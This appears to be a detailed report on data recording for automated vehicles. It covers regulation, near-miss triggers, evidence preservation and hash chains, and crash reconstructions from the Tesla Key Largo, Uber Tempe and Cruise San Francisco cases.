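Chen and Hynd describe a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) that records the operator's status and control inputs, the operating environment, and system faults. It would also log whether the automated driving system had issued a takeover request and any action it took to block a takeover it assessed as unsafe. An investigator could then tell whether the driver ignored the request or the car blocked the takeover.

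The study's analysis framework checks for inconsistencies between what the ADS planned to do, what it did, and what its maker had claimed about its safety. The motorway example below uses invented numbers to show how such checks could work.

An automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). A van in the next lane, doing 20, moves across in front of it. The recorder stores the following:

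| Seconds before impact | What the car detected | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Van 37 m ahead, drifting toward the car's lane | Held its speed |
| 3 | Van 27 m ahead, crossing the lane line | Held its speed |
| 1 | Van 7 m ahead, in the car's lane | Requested braking at 6 m/s² |
| 0 | Collision | Had braked at 6 m/s² for one second |

The brakes delivered what the software requested, so they weren't at fault. Perception also worked, since the car was tracking the van well before it crossed the line. But the car then held its speed for two seconds with a slower vehicle entering its lane. The closing speed was 10 metres per second, so steady braking from the moment the van crossed the line would have needed only

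10² ÷ (2 × 27) = 1.9 m/s²

to avoid the crash, which is gentler than many drivers brake for a red light. If the maker's safety case states that the car responds to a vehicle cutting in within half a second, the record contradicts it. A regulator could establish all of this without knowing anything about the planner, and could demand a correction.

The regulator couldn't establish why the car waited, because the record looks the same under three possible explanations. The software may have predicted that the van would drift back into its own lane. It may have predicted the cut-in correctly but given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind. Or the planner may not have generated a braking option in time.

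### Whether to require planning data

An investigator would need the planner's outputs to tell these faults apart. Chen and Hynd expect DSSAD data to help in assessing what caused an incident. The GlobalAutoRegs summary gives vehicle motion and sensor information as examples of time-series data, but these wouldn't be enough by themselves to assess the cause.

A law can reasonably omit planning data if it is mainly meant to determine responsibility and check safety claims, two other uses that Chen and Hynd describe. A court deciding whether the ADS or the driver was in control does not need the planner's scores for each path. Perception and action data are also easier to standardise. Every automated vehicle has a speed and a position, and most can list the objects around them, but one planner scores 50 candidate paths while another outputs a single path from a neural network. A regulation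 that required scores for candidate paths would favour the first kind of planner.

Data volume is a weaker reason to leave planning data out of the record, particularly now that images are mandatory. Storing 50 candidate paths and their costs ten times a second would add only about 5% to the size of the compressed video from eight cameras. Makers may have a stronger objection on grounds of commercial confidentiality, since the costs and weights reveal much about how a planner works, but an authority could read them in confidence.

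A legal duty to record a reason could also backfire. If the law required a sentence explaining each manoeuvre, manufacturers would have an incentive to supply plausible ones, and an inspector who only checked that the field was filled in would not know whether they were true.

The better compromise is to record planning data without including it in the common format. A maker could store its planner's actual outputs in its own format, for the same interval as the images, and after a serious crash hand over the software needed to read them. Applicants for EU approval already have to describe the data elements they record and how to access them, so the authority could check this in the application. For an end-to-end model, the maker would store the exact inputs and the model version.

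In an October 2026 paper to the UN, Japan raised concerns that little of end-to-end models' decision-making is visible and that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, which complicates finding the root cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the issues, then discussing whether such systems need specific requirements, and only then amending the rules. An amendment will therefore probably take some time, but companies are already putting these models on the road.

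### Near misses and a trigger nobody has agreed on

A near miss is harder to define in law than a collision, and regulators have been arguing about the definition since at least 2025.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed defining and applying a trigger based on time to collision. CLEPA and OICA, the international association of carmakers, had submitted a joint position on such a trigger on October 31 (GlobalAutoRegs). *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles*, their later paper on trucks and buses, explains their general concern about sensitive triggers most clearly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, they argued that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger if the recorder has to keep the data for several months. They preferred a trigger based on a detected collision, possibly supplemented by one linked to the airbag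 system or by a new independent trigger.

The concern about memory is valid. If hard braking for a traffic jam counts as an event, a truck may make hundreds of recordings in a few months, and a recorder with fixed space could overwrite a real crash. This is a reason to give collisions their own protected storage while still recording near misses. A recorder triggered only by detected collisions stores nothing about a truck that missed a cyclist by ten centimetres.

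Time to collision is also hard to define. Regulation 2022/1426 contains two formulas. For a vehicle ahead in the same lane, time to collision is the distance to that vehicle divided by the difference in speed. For someone crossing, it is the car's distance to the line along which they are moving, divided by the car's speed. If the car is travelling at 13.9 metres per second and is 45 metres from the line on which the woman is walking, the second formula gives 3.2 seconds, whether she is about to step into the road or has already crossed and is walking away from it. A legal trigger would need a further condition about where she will be when the car arrives. That condition would depend on the car's forecast, which may be what went wrong.

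The Commission has since tested several measures on SHRP2, an American collection of recordings from ordinary drivers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision scored 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means it would indicate more danger for a random crash than for a random stretch of normal driving about 83% of the time. The gap to the vehicle in front scored slightly better, at 0.883.

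Those scores are respectable, but crashes are so rare that even a good measure produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a threshold wrongly triggers a recording in 1% of ordinary minutes. A robotaxi that drives ten hours a day would make six unnecessary recordings a day, or about 2,200 a year, compared with perhaps a handful of real near misses. Software can sort through that many recordings, so the trigger could still be worth having. But nobody should publish the raw count as a company's number of near misses.

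The UN group has also not yet settled what the car must record after it has brought itself to a safe stop. In September 2026 the UK asked whether the ADS feature counts as switched off at that point and what the DSSAD should store afterwards, and it set out three possible solutions for recording after a vehicle leaves its permitted operating conditions. The answer could matter if an automated car stops in a live motorway lane and another vehicle hits it a minute later. The EU's list of 17 occurrences applies only while the ADS is active, so if the system has turned itself off by then, the list doesn't require the car to log the collision.

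## Preserving the record and obtaining it after a crash

A recording that meets every legal requirement still has to survive the crash, and investigators have to be able to get and read it. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, the car sent its data to the manufacturer almost immediately, but the victims' lawyers didn't see the most important part for more than five years.

### From the impact to usable evidence

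The recorder first needs enough power to finish writing. Suppose it records for four seconds after the impact and takes one more second to move the last data to permanent storage. If the recorder and its cameras draw 50 watts, they need 250 joules. A capacitor of C farads that discharges from 12 volts to 6 supplies

½ × C × (12² − 6²) = 54C joules

so C has to be about 4.6. A pack of supercapacitors that fits in one hand can store that much, which leaves little excuse for losing data because the crash cut a battery cable.

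The memory also has to withstand impact, water and fire. Engineers can seal it and mount it away from the parts of the car that crumple. Uploading a copy protects the data if the car burns, but the manufacturer then holds that copy.

Once the recording is saved, the recorder should lock the file so that the ring buffer can't overwrite it. After that, the main danger is someone switching the car's computer back on, which can start software updates that write to the same memory. The manufacturer also has to suspend any automatic deletion on its servers.

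An examiner then makes a forensic copy of every bit in the memory, not just the files the computer lists. Deleting a file often removes only its listing, and the contents stay until the computer overwrites them. The examiner works on the copy and leaves the original alone.

A custody record lists who held the memory, when, and what they did with it. Without one, either side in a lawsuit can suggest that someone altered the data before it reached court.

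Finally, an examiner has to decode the data. A stored speed value of 500 could mean 50.0 km/h or 5.00 metres per second (18 km/h). To know which, the examiner needs the manufacturer's definitions or a lot of investigation.

### How hash chains and signatures reveal changes

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint is meant to be impractical.

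In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint. A toy version, far too weak for real use, is simple enough for a pocket calculator:

new fingerprint = remainder of (31 × previous fingerprint + entry) ÷ 997

The three entries below are a car's speeds in km/h, and the chain starts from 1. Someone later changes the second speed from 48 to 38, so that the car seems to have braked earlier.

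| Entry | Original speed | Original fingerprint | Altered speed | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 81 | 50 | 81 |
| 2 | 48 | 565 | 38 | 555 |
| 3 | 30 | 596 | 30 | 286 |

The third speed is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint is different because it depends on everything before it. An investigator who knows that the original chain ended in 596 can tell that someone has changed the log.

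The person who changed the speed could also replace the stored fingerprints with 555 and 286, so the investigator needs a trustworthy copy of the original last fingerprint, 596. A secure chip in the recorder can provide this by signing 596 with a secret key. Anyone can check this digital signature with a matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. But a manufacturer that kept a copy of the secret key could sign an altered log, so it is safer for the car to also send the last fingerprint to an outside organisation within seconds of the crash.

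An intact chain doesn't prove that the log is accurate or complete. If a faulty sensor read 48 km/h when the car was doing 60, the recorder would fingerprint and sign the 48. If the software never detected a pedestrian, the log would have no entry about her. Someone could also delete entries from the end, since the first two entries form a valid chain on their own, ending in 565. The recorder should therefore sign the number of entries along with the last fingerprint.

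### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee, who said he was using Autopilot, was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes how the Tesla hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Angulo was seriously injured.

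When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally compresses the relevant data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla's system should list the file under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, unpack it, and store the contents under a second ID for the trip. Tesla can then produce an "augmented video" of what the car detected and planned.

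In this case the upload worked. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, that Tesla's headquarters sent the car an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator made the first attempt to get the data from the car by taking two of its computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied data from the computer that ran the screen and told him the data was corrupted. The snapshot was on the other computer, which ran Autopilot. The technician testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew the testimony and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

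The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs. It says it searched for the snapshot under both IDs, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent it.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Highway Patrol. A hacker working for the plaintiffs, known online as greentheonly, says Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. He objected because that could have destroyed the deleted file, and worked from a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the key data and Tesla's confirmation of receipt.

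Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers from the start. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had hidden the data on purpose. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence of that and called Tesla's failure to locate the data negligent. She refused to rule against Tesla without a trial, partly because the plaintiffs had the data three months before the trial was due to begin. Tesla had to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and testing the data.

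The plaintiffs' video from the snapshot shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path through the parked Tahoe. The plaintiffs said that two minutes of radar readings in separate log data showed the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away. The table shows what these distances mean at a steady 62 mph.

| Detection | Distance | Time to impact | Steady braking needed to stop |
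|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe on radar (plaintiffs' claim) | 350 ft (107 m) | 3.8 s | 3.6 m/s² |
| Vehicle in the video | 170 ft (52 m) | 1.9 s | 7.4 m/s² |
| Pedestrian in the video | 116 ft (35 m) | 1.3 s | 10.9 m/s² |

Based on the video alone, the car could have stopped only by braking almost as hard as possible the moment it detected the vehicle. If the radar claim is correct, firm braking would have been enough. However, a radar echo is weaker evidence of an obstacle than video, because signs and bridges produce echoes too. An investigator would want both records to judge when the car should have reacted.

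Both sides used the video at trial. Tesla's lawyer argued that it proved McGee had enough time to react, while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn him the road was ending. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the awards as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

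Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed briefs supporting the company, and the Chamber lists the case as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

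A fingerprint of the snapshot held by an outside organisation would have prevented part of the dispute by showing from the first day that the snapshot existed. A matching receipt from Tesla's server would have shown that the company had it. The car did store such a receipt, but on the same computer as the missing file.

### Who can read the manufacturer's data

Investigators can usually read an event data recorder (EDR) without the manufacturer's help, because US rules require carmakers to make a reading tool commercially available. The newest UN rules require a standard interface for the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). Under a 2015 US federal law, the data in an EDR belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and other people generally need consent, a court order or another legal ground to retrieve them.

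A manufacturer's own files are harder to obtain. After a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that only Tesla could read the data stored in the car. Federal investigators needed Tesla's cooperation to get those data and anything the car had already sent to the company's servers.

A crash victim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to produce the data, but the result depends on how well the manufacturer searches for it. The victim can instead obtain the car's memory and hire an expert to read it. This may no longer work with Teslas, since greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. Tighter access also protects owners, because a thief or stalker could learn a lot from a car's cameras and location history.

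NHTSA can demand information from any manufacturer, but it relies on the manufacturer to answer fully. The robotaxi company Cruise did not do so after a 2023 crash in San Francisco.

### What the public crash reports leave out

Most people outside a company never see its logs. In the United States, they rely on the crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. NHTSA issued the third amended version in April 2025. It took effect on June 16, 2025, and applies for three years from the date it was issued. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

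| Result of the crash | Automated driving system (ADS) | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, a struck pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deployment | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Tow-away without any of these | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage, if above $1,000 or in certain smaller crashes | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

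Under the previous version, companies had one day to report most of the serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this forced them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often took several days to follow up. NHTSA estimates that the new version reduces reporting work from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. The longer deadline does little harm if the company preserves its data in the meantime.

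Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA can refuse, but when it agrees, outsiders lose the items they need most. Suppose a robotaxi struck a pedestrian, and the public report shows that it was going straight with its ADS engaged. The narrative could show whether she ran out from behind a van or had already been on the crossing for several seconds. Without it, outsiders can't tell these two crashes apart. They also need the version name to check whether similar crashes stopped after an update.

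Even the simple fields are easy to misread. "Engaged" means that the system was on, or that someone tried and failed to switch it on, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so a person may have been driving at the moment of impact. According to NHTSA's page on the data, companies have also reported driver assistance as automated driving and the reverse.

Comparing companies by their number of reports is worse still. A company only has to report crashes it learns about, which favours companies whose cars don't send crash data automatically. The reports also don't include the miles each fleet has driven, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from them. Level 2 tow-aways dropped out of the reporting requirement in June 2025, so a fall in Level 2 reports after that date doesn't mean that the cars became safer.

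The reports are still useful for finding crashes worth investigating further, particularly if several are similar. They don't cover dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash, such as that of the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, although NHTSA can investigate such incidents separately.

### Why companies keep crash data to themselves

Companies rarely share more than the law requires. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people who worked with automated-driving data at twelve organisations. The interviews took place in 2023 and lasted 50 to 90 minutes each. Half of the participants were in the traditional car industry and half, including a university professor, were in specialised automated-driving organisations.

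The interviewees agreed that sharing data would be useful. One said that many cars drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data repeatedly. They didn't consider privacy a serious obstacle, because most of their organisations already blurred faces. They were more worried that crash data would reveal how a company works. A collection of dangerous events shows what the company considers dangerous. One team, for example, searched for people lying on the ground, because a cyclist or motorcyclist often ends up there after a collision. The data can also reveal unreleased sensors, the structure of a learned model, the situations in which it fails, and who might be liable.

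The second barrier was the belief that safety knowledge gives a company a competitive advantage. One interviewee called the data "the new gold." Finding the important moments in a huge volume of recordings takes a lot of work, and another interviewee's company had employed 600 to 700 people to label data.

Twelve interviews can show that these motives exist but not how common they are. Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through their own networks, which may have favoured more open people, and they acknowledge that the interviews reflect a Western viewpoint. The interviewees' confidence about privacy also warrants some caution, because the interviewees work with the footage and the people filmed had no say in the study.

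The study is about voluntary sharing with researchers and competitors. A crash victim needs one recording, not a labelled collection of thousands, so the cost of labelling is no reason to refuse. The fear of revealing a failure matters much more, because the failure is what the victim wants to prove in a lawsuit. Aviation has reduced this fear with incident reporting that emphasises learning over punishment, but such reporting can't replace evidence in a claim for damages.

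### Who should hold the recording

Blurring faces works for many research purposes but can destroy evidence needed after a crash. An investigator may need to see which way a pedestrian was looking, and perception software may respond differently to a blurred image. It is better to keep the original video, release only the relevant minutes and limit who can watch them. Courts can similarly protect trade secrets by restricting access to documents. The court sealed its order on Tesla's missing data, but the order is now public.

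| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer keeps the only copy | Trade secrets stay inside the company | Everyone depends on the company's honesty and its search |
| Investigators read the car's memory | They don't need the company's servers | Fire, damage or encryption can stop them |
| An outside custodian keeps a fingerprint | It shows that a file existed and whether anyone changed it | The file itself can still disappear |
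| An outside custodian keeps an encrypted copy | The recording survives the company's mistakes | It costs more and attracts hackers |
| Outsiders analyse the data inside the company's secure system | The data never leave | Outsiders can't easily tell what the company left out |

One interviewee favoured secure systems in which several companies could train a shared model without exchanging their data. Sandhaus and colleagues also suggest that universities act as intermediaries, and that rules distinguish knowledge essential to safety, which companies should share, from design details, which they may keep private. These are good ideas for research on near misses, but investigators of a disputed crash need the original recording, and a university that receives money or data from the manufacturer would have a conflict of interest in keeping it.

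It would be sensible for the manufacturer to deposit a fingerprint of every triggered recording with the custodian, and an encrypted copy only after a serious crash. The robotaxi in the earlier example made about 2,200 unnecessary near-miss recordings a year. At 32 bytes each, their fingerprints would take up about 70 kB, while full copies at 70 MB each would take up 154 GB. The custodian doesn't need to be able to watch the recordings. If the custodian and a court each hold half of the decryption key, neither can open a file alone. The manufacturer would also have to deposit the decoding software for every version it releases, because otherwise it might be the only one able to read the preserved files.

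## Tracing a failure through the record

An investigator with a readable recording still has to find the point at which the driving went wrong. The log may contain hundreds of signals, most of them normal, and several things may look wrong at once. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Align the clocks. Find an event that every source recorded, such as the jolt of the impact, and count all times from it.
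2. Establish who was in control during the whole period, not just at impact. It could be the automated driving system (ADS), a driver or safety operator, remote staff or a backup braking system.
3. Build one timeline from all the sources, including street cameras, photographs and witnesses.
4. At each moment, compare what was present on the road, what the software perceived, what it planned and what the car did.
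5. Find the first divergence, meaning the earliest mismatch that nothing later corrected.
6. Ask which design choice allowed it.

TRL's checks for regulators compare the car's plans and actions with its maker's safety claims. This procedure also compares those plans and actions with the actual scene, which requires camera images or other outside evidence.

Perception software constantly makes small mistakes, and most do no harm. A pedestrian's label may change for a tenth of a second without affecting the car's path, so the investigator needs to find the first mistake that lasted or led to others. Even then, knowing that the software misclassified a pedestrian isn't enough for an engineer to know what to repair. Investigators can only suspect that a design choice caused the mistake until someone reruns the event with that choice changed.

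### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV, had Uber's experimental automated driving system and a safety operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed in the last seconds before impact.

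Uber supplied most of the data, but Volvo's control modules also recorded the car's motion, and the NTSB found that the two sources agreed. The ADS had been driving for about 19 minutes when the operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched it off. A record showing only that the ADS was off at impact would therefore be misleading, as in some of the Autopilot crashes.

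| Seconds to impact | Distance left | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 109 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 101 m | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | 81 m | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | 76 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 m | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Staying still |
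| 2.5 | 49 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 29 m | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 23 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The distances assume a constant speed of 19.4 metres per second (43 mph), close to the recorded speed. The assumption is reasonable because the NTSB puts the car 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision.

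The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Uber allowed the software to brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate stopping takes

19.4² ÷ (2 × 7) = 27 m

The car had about 109 metres available when it first detected the woman. It drove 86 of those metres while the software's forecasts were wrong, which left 23 metres when the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact.

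Herzberg was walking across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, known as its tracking history, and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its history. It couldn't calculate a speed from a single position, so it treated Herzberg as stationary after each change. When she stayed in one class long enough to build up some history, the software still expected a "vehicle" or "bicycle" to follow the lane.

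Discarding the history when the label changed is the design choice most worth examining, and Uber changed it after the crash. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but it didn't need that label to predict that she would cross. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have moved 0.7 metres sideways in half a second. The right label might not have been enough either, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their measured movement, and only while the label stayed the same.

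### The second in which the car did not brake

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, it had calculated that she was fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer around her. The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency, meaning one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed.

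In an emergency, the software was designed to wait one second before braking. Uber called this action suppression and used it because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. If the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits after that second, it was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

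Police calculated that the SUV could brake at 0.92 g, or 9 metres per second squared, on that road. At that rate, it could stop from 19.4 metres per second in 21 metres, slightly less than the 23 available. Immediate braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared would not have prevented the collision but would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 16 mph.

Both results assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase. Under that limit, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 metres per second squared, and the car would still have hit her at about 34 mph. Removing the one-second pause alone would have helped very little. Within both limits, the car needed about 40 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. A correct forecast 2.5 seconds before impact would still have been just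 in time.

The car slowed from 44.8 mph to 40.5 before the alert sounded because it had planned a right turn at the next junction. An investigator who had only the speed record could mistake this for a reaction to Herzberg.

### What the operator could have seen

A camera facing the operator showed her looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, from six seconds until about one second before impact. She had looked there for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

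That conclusion depends on how early a person could have seen Herzberg. In the forward video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, when the car is 39 metres away. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled 29 metres before braking and needed another 21 to stop. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video, so the video is not good evidence of what a person in the driver's seat could see.

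The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Much of this isn't in the car's log. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB also found that the car disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's ADS was on. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement.

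Uber later made Volvo's systems available while the ADS was driving, and allowed the ADS to brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. At 19.4 metres per second, the car would have had at least 78 metres to stop, almost twice the distance it needed within the old limits.

### The Cruise car that started moving again

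On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then drove on and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) published a report on the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in a filing to a California regulator, with a redacted analysis of the crash by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

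The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | On the road | In the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane | Drives at 17.6 mph and predicts that neither will enter its lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane | Drives at 18.4 mph without braking |
| −0.25 | She is lying ahead of the car | Detects that something occupies the space ahead, brakes and steers right |
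| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | She is under the car | Stops |
| 1.83 | The dragging begins | Starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | The dragging continues | Detects a wheel-speed mismatch and starts an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The dragging has ended | Is at its final resting place |

The collision and the dragging have separate causes. Before the collision, the car correctly identified the Nissan and the woman, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a crash between them. But the planner only checked whether either would enter the car's own path, not whether they might hit each other or where she might land if they did.

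Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. But Exponent also calculated that the car could have avoided all contact by braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before that deadline. These findings are hard to reconcile. The report's redacted passages, which Stanford CIS (2024) describes as extensive, may explain the discrepancy. Stanford CIS also notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

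The comparison with human drivers is more convincing. Exponent allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and at least 1.1 seconds to brake to a stop. That is at least 3.1 seconds in total, more than the 2.9 seconds available.

The car dragged the woman because its software incorrectly identified the point of impact. The software located impacts using the tracked positions of nearby objects just beforehand. The woman was lying on the ground, and the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to respond to side impacts by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.

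The car was already in the outermost lane, so it should have been able to stay where it was. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. The dragging therefore seems to have required both a wrong impact location and a wrong map label.

Two details in the log could mislead an investigator. The software's label for the woman became intermittent before the impact, as Herzberg's had in Tempe, but this didn't affect the pullover because Cruise's collision software treated everything other than a vehicle as if it were a pedestrian. In Tempe the problem was disastrous because a new label erased the tracking history. The car made its final stop because it detected that one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, though an investigator could take the stop as a sign that the car had finally detected the woman.

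The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. An investigator who had only the list of tracked objects would have seen no sign of a person under the car.

### What Cruise knew and what regulators heard

Cruise had a 14-second video of the collision within minutes. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi and didn't mention the Nissan, and the company's leaders focused on correcting them. A 45-second recording from nine cameras, which showed the dragging, became available at 2:14 the next morning. But Cruise's system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after it had processed all the other data from the car.

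By then, some employees had found out another way. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity worked out from the remote-assistance centre's data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath. He posted this in a channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended the 6 a.m. meeting where staff discussed the movement. Even so, the communications team spent much of that day telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her.

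Cruise briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the same day. According to Quinn Emanuel, its staff intended to play the full video and answer questions, and nobody pointed out the dragging. In the NHTSA meeting, the video kept freezing, and at least two participants recalled that the presenter paused it after the initial impact and did not resume it. NHTSA received the video file less than three hours later.

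Investigators could time the car's movements to a hundredth of a second, but they could not establish which version of the video the DMV saw. The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped, while most of the Cruise employees who attended the meeting say they played the full version. An examination of the presenter's computer couldn't settle the question.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the agency requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the one-day report, and the ten-day report repeated the same account. Cruise added the dragging in its 30-day report, on November 3, after General Motors pressed it to.

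Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. That last point deserves some caution, because the firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors but no regulators, and it heard second-hand accounts of employees who were relieved that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise then paused all its driving nationwide and issued a software recall. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24% of its staff.

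In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms. The charge concerns the written report, so it doesn't directly contradict Quinn Emanuel's finding about the briefings, but it is a much harsher judgement of Cruise's conduct on the same day.

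Companies should give regulators a written timeline along with the video. A line that read "1.83 seconds: car moves off with pedestrian underneath" would have been hard to miss in those meetings.

### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In response to a 2025 news report of a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta, NHTSA opened an evaluation of how the company's automated driving system behaves around such buses, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. A case in Austin revealed the most about remote assistance. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that a worker wrongly answered "No" when asked whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals.

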